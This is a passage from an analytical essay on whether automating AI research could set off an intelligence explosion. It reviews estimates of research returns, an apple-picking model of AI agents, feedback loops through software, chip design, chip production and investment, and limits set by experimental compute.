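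In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts at today's pace, as if automation had no immediate effect. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. The chips could then run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. Leading companies currently employ thousands of people. Even if most of the AI researchers got in each other's way, progress would probably jump before the feedback had any effect.

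Whether progress then kept accelerating would still depend on r. If r were 0.73, the lower bound of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, and λ were 1, each doubling would take about 30 percent longer than the last, so progress would slow after the initial burst.

### How far to trust the numbers

Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Research effort is especially hard to measure. For chess programs, one can count only the people who work on the best engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts near zero. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1 when the narrow count also triples, but 6 when the wide count grows by 20 percent. A count of people who publish papers includes academics whose work no laboratory uses but leaves out people in neighbouring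 fields whose ideas turn out to matter.

Erdil and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that measures of effort often explain past progress no better than assuming that effort makes no difference. A measure should pass this test before anyone uses it to make predictions. Research surely does matter, so the data series are probably too short and too smooth to show its effect. The record for language models covers little more than a decade, in which researchers, spending and efficiency all rose steadily together. An analyst can calculate a ratio between two of these trends but has almost no way to tell what caused what.

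Compute rose along with them, and may deserve part of the credit that these estimates give to ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in efficiency when a model trains on a lot of compute and much smaller ones at low compute. With the chips of 2012 it would have looked like a modest improvement. If many advances are like this, r would be lower in a laboratory whose stock of chips had stopped growing, which is the situation a software-only explosion assumes. (Experiments also use compute, a separate limit that a later section takes up.)

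Accounting for other gaps in the data could raise estimates of r. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later fine-tuning and the tools that developers build around a model. They also measure the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though part of that came from better chips. The equations also treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, gains in capability are worth more than the equations imply.

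Economists have tested Jones's equation only against technologies that grow by a few percent a year, not at the speeds an intelligence explosion would involve. The value of r will also fall as software nears its ceiling. A measured r of 1.4 describes past research, so it's a reasonable guess for the next few doublings but a poor one for the twentieth.

### Apples within reach

These estimates also treat AI labour as cheaper human labour. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were already improving AI software by early 2026, yet laboratories still needed human researchers. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach the whole tree, while agents pick faster for the same money but only up to a certain height.

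Let s be the share of apples within the agents' reach. Let h be human effort so far and a agent effort, each scaled so that one unit reduces the apples within reach to 1/e, or 37 percent, of what was there. Then

apples left = s·e^(−h−a) + (1 − s)·e^(−h)

The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only people do. Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples. As a grows, the first term approaches zero and the second stays the same, so however long the agents work, at least 60 percent of the apples people left will remain on the tree. People could have got the same result with 0.51 extra units of their own effort, about three quarters of the effort they need to pick half the tree.

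In this model, an unlimited supply of agents is worth a fixed amount of human work. A second agent adds hardly anything, because the first has already picked the apples that agents can reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a typical optimization problem. A laboratory should spend on agents first, since they are cheap, then pay people again once the low branches are nearly bare. People then pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per hour as before, so the agents move progress forward once but don't change its pace.

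That is very different from the loop in Jones's equation, where more AI labour makes progress faster for as long as the labour is there. The difference arises because Jones represents the state of knowledge with a single number, A, so ten shallow improvements can equal one deep one, while Cunningham and Shetty count the low and high apples separately.

Their examples fit this picture fairly well. Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but they adjusted settings rather than introducing new ideas. In a public contest to reach GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the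 time by 21 percent in one step, and other developers have since used it in much larger models. Two of the steps credited to AI cut it by about 1 percent each. However, Muon came early, when there was more time to save, and all these examples date from spring 2026 or before, while newer agents can do more.

The model includes recursive self-improvement because the apples each generation picks help the next one reach higher. Suppose each apple picked makes the next robot 2 centimetres taller. If there are 0.6 apples per centimetre at the height a robot can just reach, an extra centimetre of height brings in 0.6 apples, which add 1.2 centimetres to its successor, and the gains grow with each generation. At 0.4 apples per centimetre, the successor gains only 0.8 centimetres, and the gains shrink. Progress is self-sustaining only where there are more than 0.5 apples per centimetre. In terms of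 METR's time horizon, one doubling has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.

No single r describes such a tree. Agents might pass through a dense stretch, where each generation improves faster than the last, and then stall at a sparse one. They could also struggle for years just below a dense stretch. People have picked from every height, so the historical record gives an average over the whole tree and is weak evidence about the branches just above an agent's present reach. The model also allows agents to grow taller than people and pick apples that no person could reach.

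Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improving version a proof of concept, and they have no measurements of how hard the remaining discoveries are to make. Their model also leaves out the way one discovery can make others easier. For example, the Muon optimizer gave agents a new method with its own settings to tune. If people and agents keep making discoveries easier for each other in this way, progress could look smooth, and agents would be worth more than a fixed amount of human work.

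### Values on both sides of the threshold

The estimates support the claim that ideas get harder to find, in software as in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI imply that progress would slow if the only feedback came from earlier ideas making later ones easier. The data don't settle whether AI labour would grow fast enough to make up for this. Most central values for AI are at or above 1, but only one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals excludes values below 1, and defensible choices of inputs to the naive method give values from 0.4 to 3.3.

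Forethought's conclusion that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown is a fair reading of the central values. It does not show that the loop will accelerate, because growth in compute has probably inflated the estimates by an unknown amount, and the omitted factors that would raise r are just as hard to quantify.

AI companies could narrow the range because they know how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and how much compute each recent model took to train. Outsiders have had to guess at most of this since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how laboratories divide the compute they use to run AI for their own research.

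## How software, chip design and chip production feed back into AI progress

The estimates of r for software assume a fixed stock of chips. But AI can also help make more and better chips, and more computing power leads to better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and methods that produce AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips, so the same factories produce more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more factories. If the software loop fades, the other two could still sustain a slower acceleration.

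### Software

The software loop, which the earlier equations describe, needs no new hardware. AI already finds some of the better methods and faster programs that drive it. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). OpenAI has its models write kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's basic operations on a chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that for selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took up half of the running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

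Researchers and engineers at AI companies still do the rest of the work, and AI would have to take over all of it to close the feedback loop. One cycle of this loop takes about three months, the time needed to train a leading model, although developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it about 50 percent likely that this loop alone could keep progress accelerating after full automation. That is a judgement, based largely on the estimates of r in the previous section. It leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. (Whether laboratories would run short of compute for experiments is a question for the next section.)

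They also estimate how far software could improve before it reached physical limits. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, and a person learns with something like 10^24, software could improve 100,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. They guess that learning efficiency could then improve another ten-million-fold beyond the human brain. The total improvement would be a factor of 10^12, or about 25 years of progress at a threefold gain per year. The ten-million-fold figure is very uncertain, because nobody has built anything that learns more efficiently than a brain.

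### Chip technology

Nvidia and other companies design chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. In this work, AI was first applied to chip layout. AlphaChip, which Google published in 2021, places the blocks of a chip one at a time and learns by trial and error which arrangements work well, for instance because they need less wiring. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that it did more of the layout with each generation. Google trains its AI models on TPUs, so this was already a small feedback loop.

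By 2026, AI was also designing circuits. AlphaEvolve proposed a counterintuitive design so efficient that Google built it into its next TPUs. Researchers at Berkeley used the same agent to design rules for which data a processor should keep in its fast local memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days their system beat the best existing rule by 5.3 percent on one set of tasks. On an older test that people had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to gain another 0.9 percent, so the diminishing returns Thorstad describes evidently apply to AI too.

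Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described larger savings in March 2026. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. That used to take eight engineers ten months. An AI system now does it overnight on a single graphics chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Other systems produce circuits that Dally called "totally bizarre" and 20 or 30 percent better than human designs. The slowest part of a project is checking that the design works, and Nvidia still has to do much of that by emulating the chip and running experiments. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that Dally would like to ask an AI for a new graphics chip and have the design a couple of days later, but he said Nvidia was still a long way from that.

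Companies that sell chip design software also report gains, which are much larger for single steps than for whole projects. Cadence says its agents can cut a typical five-week round of checking to less than a day. Its competitor Synopsys claims up to a 50-fold speed-up for a comparable step. But for the whole process of turning a written specification into checked code, which takes a team four to six months, Synopsys claims only a twofold gain, or up to fivefold in select cases. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, which collected these figures, notes that they all come from the vendors or their customers. Turning the code into a physical layout is harder to speed up, because a single run of the layout software can take days or weeks.

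Some small teams have let AI do nearly all of a chip's design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a group of agents that designed and checked an AI accelerator in 80 hours. The start-up Architect Labs says its system produced a chip design called Redwood in less than two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Both designs run on programmable chips, which engineers can rewire to imitate a new design. Architect Labs says Redwood would run AI models 1.75 times as fast as a small Nvidia computer for robots. Buntz (2026) points out in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that this figure is a projection, because no factory has made the chip.

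AI is also starting to help with manufacturing methods. To print tiny patterns accurately, engineers must simulate how light behaves on its way to the silicon. Google DeepMind reports that the chipmaking company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulation software several times faster. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that Synopsys is developing agents that simulate manufacturing processes and prepare masks, the stencils for the circuit patterns. These tools speed up the calculations, but a new process still has to work in a real factory.

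### From a chip's design to the data centre

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long one cycle of the chip technology loop takes. The chip runs finished models and is not meant for training new ones. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months, with help from its own models, to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

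AI seems to have contributed only a small part of that speed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the models started from components that engineers had already optimized and searched for better settings. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reports that this made parts of the chip significantly smaller and saved weeks. In OpenAI's tests, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the Nvidia systems tested, though this was mostly the work of engineers at OpenAI and its partner Broadcom.

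By SemiAnalysis's dates, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached tape-out, when a finished design is sent for manufacture, around autumn 2025. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026 and more the next year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The steps after design therefore took at least a year, so the feedback loop would have taken more than a year even if AI had designed the chip in a day.

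Factories can begin to print a new chip design within weeks, but the new chips make little difference until there are many of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about 12 months to print as many AI chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from them, which has been doubling about once a year. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, it takes about seven months. A company could benefit sooner by giving the first new chips to its AI researchers.

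To close this loop, AI would have to do all the research and design work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect that to happen later than in software because the tasks are more varied and many experiments require physical equipment. AI companies also have less access to the data, since much of the expertise passes from one specialist to the next. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys the use of language models from chip design to running data centres and finds that most systems handle a single stage. It concludes that the results so far set out a research agenda and are not evidence that AI can replace the specialists.

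Davidson and his co-authors still put the chance that this loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 65 percent, higher than their estimate for software. Historically, each doubling of all the resources for hardware research brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. They adjust this figure down because AI would supply only the thinking and because chips are now closer to their physical limits. They expect that present technology could improve about a hundredfold more, and that very different kinds of chips could improve about a millionfold in total before approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

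### Why better chips have not already caused a runaway

Computers still help engineers design better computers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers now run their design software on the company's own new processors, which made two of the main programs 1.5 times faster. A sceptic can fairly ask why AI should dramatically change this familiar process.

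Chan and colleagues answered that design tools speed up only a few of the steps, and people do the rest. Suppose running design software takes a tenth of a project's time and engineers' work takes the rest. Processors 1.5 times as fast would shorten the project by about 3 percent, and infinitely fast ones by only 10 percent. Better chips have done little to speed up the engineers' work, which has depended on how many engineers the industry hired. If AI does that work too, better chips speed up the whole project.

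The reply explains why there has been no runaway so far, but it doesn't show that AI will take over the remaining work. Sagar Karandikar, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Tom's Hardware that there is "still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying the ideas and AI working out the details. One way to check whether that is changing is to track the number of engineers needed for each doubling of chip performance. That number has risen for half a century, and it should start to fall if AI is replacing them.

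### Chip production

Factories can also add computing power by making more chips of the same quality. AI does very little of this work so far. Machines already process and move the silicon inside a modern chip factory, but people build the factory, install its equipment, keep it running and make most of what it needs. To complete the feedback loop, AI and robots would have to do all of this, including mining and transporting the raw materials. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate this work last because it is so varied and so much of it is physical. This feedback loop also has the longest delay, since a new factory takes years to build.

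Nevertheless, they give this loop the best chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, about 80 percent. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, which gives exponential growth at a constant rate. If the robots also get even slightly better at their work, the growth rate rises. Scarce materials could lower it, although in the past people have usually found ways around shortages. The argument is simple and fairly convincing, but it applies only once robots can do every necessary job.

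This loop could also run for a long time. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold if people captured all the energy the sun emits.

How fast it could eventually run is much less clear. One comparison is with fruit flies, which grow from egg to adult in about a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population and its total brain capacity can double in days. This shows that it's physically possible to copy something that computes very quickly. But it's weak evidence about factories, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and no known process makes advanced chips in anything like the way flies make brains.

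### How the three loops combine

The table gives the estimates for each loop by itself. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it can measure progress in both chips and software.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12 |
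| Chip technology | All research and design in the chip industry | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | about 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | All labour to build and run chip factories | Years, to build a factory | about 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

The loops add to each other, so two that are each too weak to accelerate progress may be strong enough together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90 percent for all three loops. These estimates are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, in which case the chance that at least one of the three accelerates would be 96.5 percent. So they must think that if one loop fails to accelerate, the others are more likely to fail too, which is reasonable when the same AI systems would drive all of them.

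Because of the delays, the order in which the feedback loops take effect matters. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design can sustain an acceleration, and progress speeds up only as robots build more factories. It starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and becomes extremely fast much later. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and chips drive the acceleration after a pause. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI is so capable that it shortens the delays in making chips. A burst of software progress could therefore lead to a long wait for factories or straight into further acceleration, depending on how far it goes.

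The loops also differ in who could stop them. A software explosion could happen inside one company that already had enough chips. An explosion that needed better chips would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many more factories would favour countries that can expand heavy industry quickly, such as China.

### The loop through money

A fourth loop is financial and works even if AI does no research. OpenAI calls it a "flywheel". Better chips and data centres make it cheaper to train and run models, better models attract more customers, and revenue from those customers pays for the next generation of chips. Solomonoff's AI researchers depended on a similar loop, because they could multiply only as fast as someone bought machines for them.

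A company that could buy chips only with the earnings from its existing chips would expand slowly. Suppose it spends $100 million on chips that earn $130 million over three years, after running costs. It can then buy 1.3 times as many chips at the same price, a growth rate of about 9 percent a year. The stock of AI chips has been growing many times faster than that because investors and profitable parent companies pay for chips years before AI earns the money back.

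Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the 2026 capital spending plans of the four biggest spenders: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI reportedly had $10 billion, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also earn money from AI and don't spend all of their budgets on it, but it suggests that expected revenue drives the spending far more than present revenue does.

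Funding that depends on expectations can also disappear. By late October 2026, the same four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), and Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in because of the boom. On 5 November, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries.

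A fall in share prices doesn't stop factories already under construction, but it makes the next ones more expensive to finance. The loop can then run in reverse: less money buys fewer chips, AI improves more slowly, and investors have less reason to pay for more factories. Even if AI could do all the research, the chip loops would slow if nobody would pay for the chips.

### A condition for all the loops together

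Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the research loops and the money loop into one economic model. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth accelerates without limit if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

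- f_Y is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, in hardware research and in research on all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A are the diminishing returns in those three kinds of research.
- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, so 1−α is the share that goes to labour.

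To understand the condition, suppose that the total amount of AI labour doubles. AI labour depends on the efficiency of software, the quality of chips and the number of chips. If AI does a share f_S of software research, then software research effort rises by f_S doublings. Each doubling of effort improves software by 1/β_S doublings, so software improves by f_S/β_S doublings. Similarly, chip quality improves by f_H/β_H doublings, where f_H and β_H are the corresponding values for research on chip quality.

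The number of chips depends on how much the economy can spend. AI labour raises output directly, by f_Y doublings, and improves general technology, by f_A/β_A. Better technology raises output, which leads to more investment in machines and buildings, and these raise output again. That is why the last term is also divided by 1−α. With a labour share of 0.6, each 1 percent gain in technology eventually raises output by about 1.7 percent.

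The sum is therefore the number of further doublings of AI labour that one doubling causes, so it is another version of Burtsev's reproduction number, with the same threshold of 1.

For an example, take β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1, in line with the estimates in the previous section, and a labour share of 0.6:

| What AI automates | Goods and services | Software research | Hardware research | Other research | Sum |
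|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All other research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 13.3% of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

Automating all software research would only just reach the threshold at which growth accelerates, as would automating a fifth of hardware research. Growth would also accelerate if AI did slightly more than 13 percent of the tasks in every field, even though people would still do most of the work. Automating all research in medicine, agricultural science and the other remaining fields would not reach the threshold, because ideas in those fields get harder to find too quickly.

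The condition can also be used to quantify the reply about design software. If computers do a tenth of hardware research and nothing else, the sum is 0.5. Feedback then nearly doubles the long-run growth of computing power, but this growth still depends on adding human researchers and does not become runaway growth.

The low thresholds depend heavily on β_H. The value of 0.2 is based on the number of transistors on a chip, and the alternative measure in Bloom and colleagues' study gives 0.4. With 0.4, AI would have to do 40 percent of hardware research instead of 20, or about 20 percent of everything instead of 13. β_H should also rise as chips approach their physical limits. A loop that passes the threshold today because of hardware could fall below it once chips have made the last hundredfold improvement possible with present technology.

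### Six years to a singularity

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When AI automates all of software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. With the values in the table, this level of automation gives a sum of 1.33. Without the 5 percent, the sum would be exactly 1, so a small amount of automation outside software can turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

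The most important assumption in the condition above is that more work on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of work on the others. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks in a field and the amount of AI labour grows 1,024-fold, total research effort grows fourfold, even with no more people working on the remaining 80 percent. Each further 1,024-fold increase brings another fourfold gain. Real projects often have bottlenecks that prevent this. A thousand times as many chip designs are of little use if the same few engineers have to test them all. The authors report that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, which is discussed in the section on tasks that resist automation.

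The condition also leaves out delays. We can use it to predict whether growth will accelerate, but predicting when requires further assumptions about how quickly research turns into working software, chips and factories. In the table's last row, most of what lifts the sum above 1 comes from hardware research, where each turn of the loop takes a year or more. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, only two generations of factories can be built in six years. By Ord's theorem, a real singularity can't happen in that time unless the turns become much shorter. A very large increase in AI capability would still be possible, since software improves on a cycle of months.

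## Limits inside AI research: compute, data and time

A burst of software progress would have to run on roughly the chips a laboratory already has. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, but it doesn't get twice as many chips for testing their ideas. It also has to wait for the tests to finish, and it needs data to train the next model. Any of these limits could hold back the software loop, even if the returns to research are above 1.

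### Researchers and experiments

AI researchers often can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new method will work, so they train one model with the method and one without it, and compare the results. Such trials use most of a laboratory's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

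How much extra researchers would help without extra experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table holds compute fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and shows research effort as a multiple of today's:

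| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration in this model, but not always an intelligence explosion in the wider sense. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A year's progress at today's pace would then take 12 days. With a σ of 0.5, the same researchers could only double the pace.

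Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a much larger or faster workforce could speed it up a lot. They are probably right about the slowdown, which would mean that compute is not the only thing limiting research today. But a large slowdown from losing researchers doesn't imply a large speedup from adding them. In the first row of the table, where σ is 0.5, losing nine tenths of the researchers slows progress most, yet adding researchers helps least because they have to share the same compute.

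### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress accelerates in each case. If σ is above 1, it accelerates when r is above 1, as in the usual test. If σ is exactly 1, the weight of compute reduces r. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about two thirds, based on how laboratories divide their research spending. This reduces their central estimates of r for AI by two thirds, to about 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

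σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages go up by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The estimate of σ is based on how AI companies responded to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have started using far more compute per researcher. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The sources include staff counts, financial statements, job advertisements and the rental prices of chips.

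Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the compute used in experiments. They assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train models, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is very different from the estimate above, in which experiments took 90 percent, but the size of the ratio doesn't matter for their method as long as it stayed constant.

They then fitted two models. The first treats raw compute as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed stock of chips. The second assumes that the compute needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to the compute used to train a company's AI models, so the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments. It gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would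 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. In the first model, they were buying more of an input that had become cheaper, which suggests it could replace labour. In the second, they were spending a growing share on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

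Neither estimate is secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first model's σ fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold of 1, and too close to it to determine from the data which side is correct. The second model has a worse problem. If experiments always use a third as much compute as training does, the number of near-frontier experiments never changed at any of the companies, so the effect of changing it can't be estimated from the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

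The paper is therefore more useful for identifying the crucial question than for answering it. That question is whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues agree that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow this way, and that nobody yet knows whether they must. More recent theory hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves limits on experiments and training to future research.

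### Improvements that needed more compute

The history of AI methods gives another reason to doubt that software could improve rapidly on fixed hardware. According to a widely cited estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had less than a twofold effect. Together, those they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the remaining inventions contributed less than another tenfold, which puts the total gain at small scale below 100-fold.

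Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing language. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew because the training runs were larger, not because the transformer had improved. By extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training data. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest test model had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the leading models of 2023 were thousands of times larger.

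If they are right, some of the apparently steady stream of inventions was a few inventions whose value grew as companies bought more chips. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period. This supports the earlier warning that past estimates of r may be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would improve larger training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. An AI whose task was to improve itself on fixed chips would look for methods of that kind instead, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

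The contest to train a model to GPT-2's level, described earlier, gives this reply some support. Participants made training 32 times as fast without moving to larger models. People can evidently find large efficiency gains at small scale, although the participants could draw on ideas that others had developed with far more compute. It remains uncertain whether such gains would also lead to more capable AI, since participants only had to reach an old level of performance faster.

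### How much small experiments can reveal

If researchers can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. That would give research a large boost, but in Whitfill and Wu's second model it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless the predictions keep getting better. They might, if AI researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

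Extrapolating from small experiments has had mixed results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule recommended too little data. Other researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, following the old rule would have required 3.7 times as much compute for the same performance at the scale of 2023. In their own study, however, a series of small tests of increasing size showed that the transformer's lead over the LSTM was growing, while a single small test would have made the transformer look only moderately better.

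Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. This helps only if experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train today's best model with a tenth of the compute. It can then run ten times as many experiments at that level. But if it uses the discovery to train a far more capable model, and only experiments close to that model's level are informative, it can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues mention two other ways around the compute limit: methods that rely less on compute, and improvements that researchers can find without any experiment.

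Researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026) tested this by varying how much Opus 5.0, an Anthropic model, thought while it worked on AI research tasks. In the most demanding of four settings, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its "compute multiplier", a measure of how much it got out of its compute, rose as it thought more. So thinking can replace some experimental compute, at least over the range tested. But the gain may not last. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents' progress on the GPT-2 training task levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

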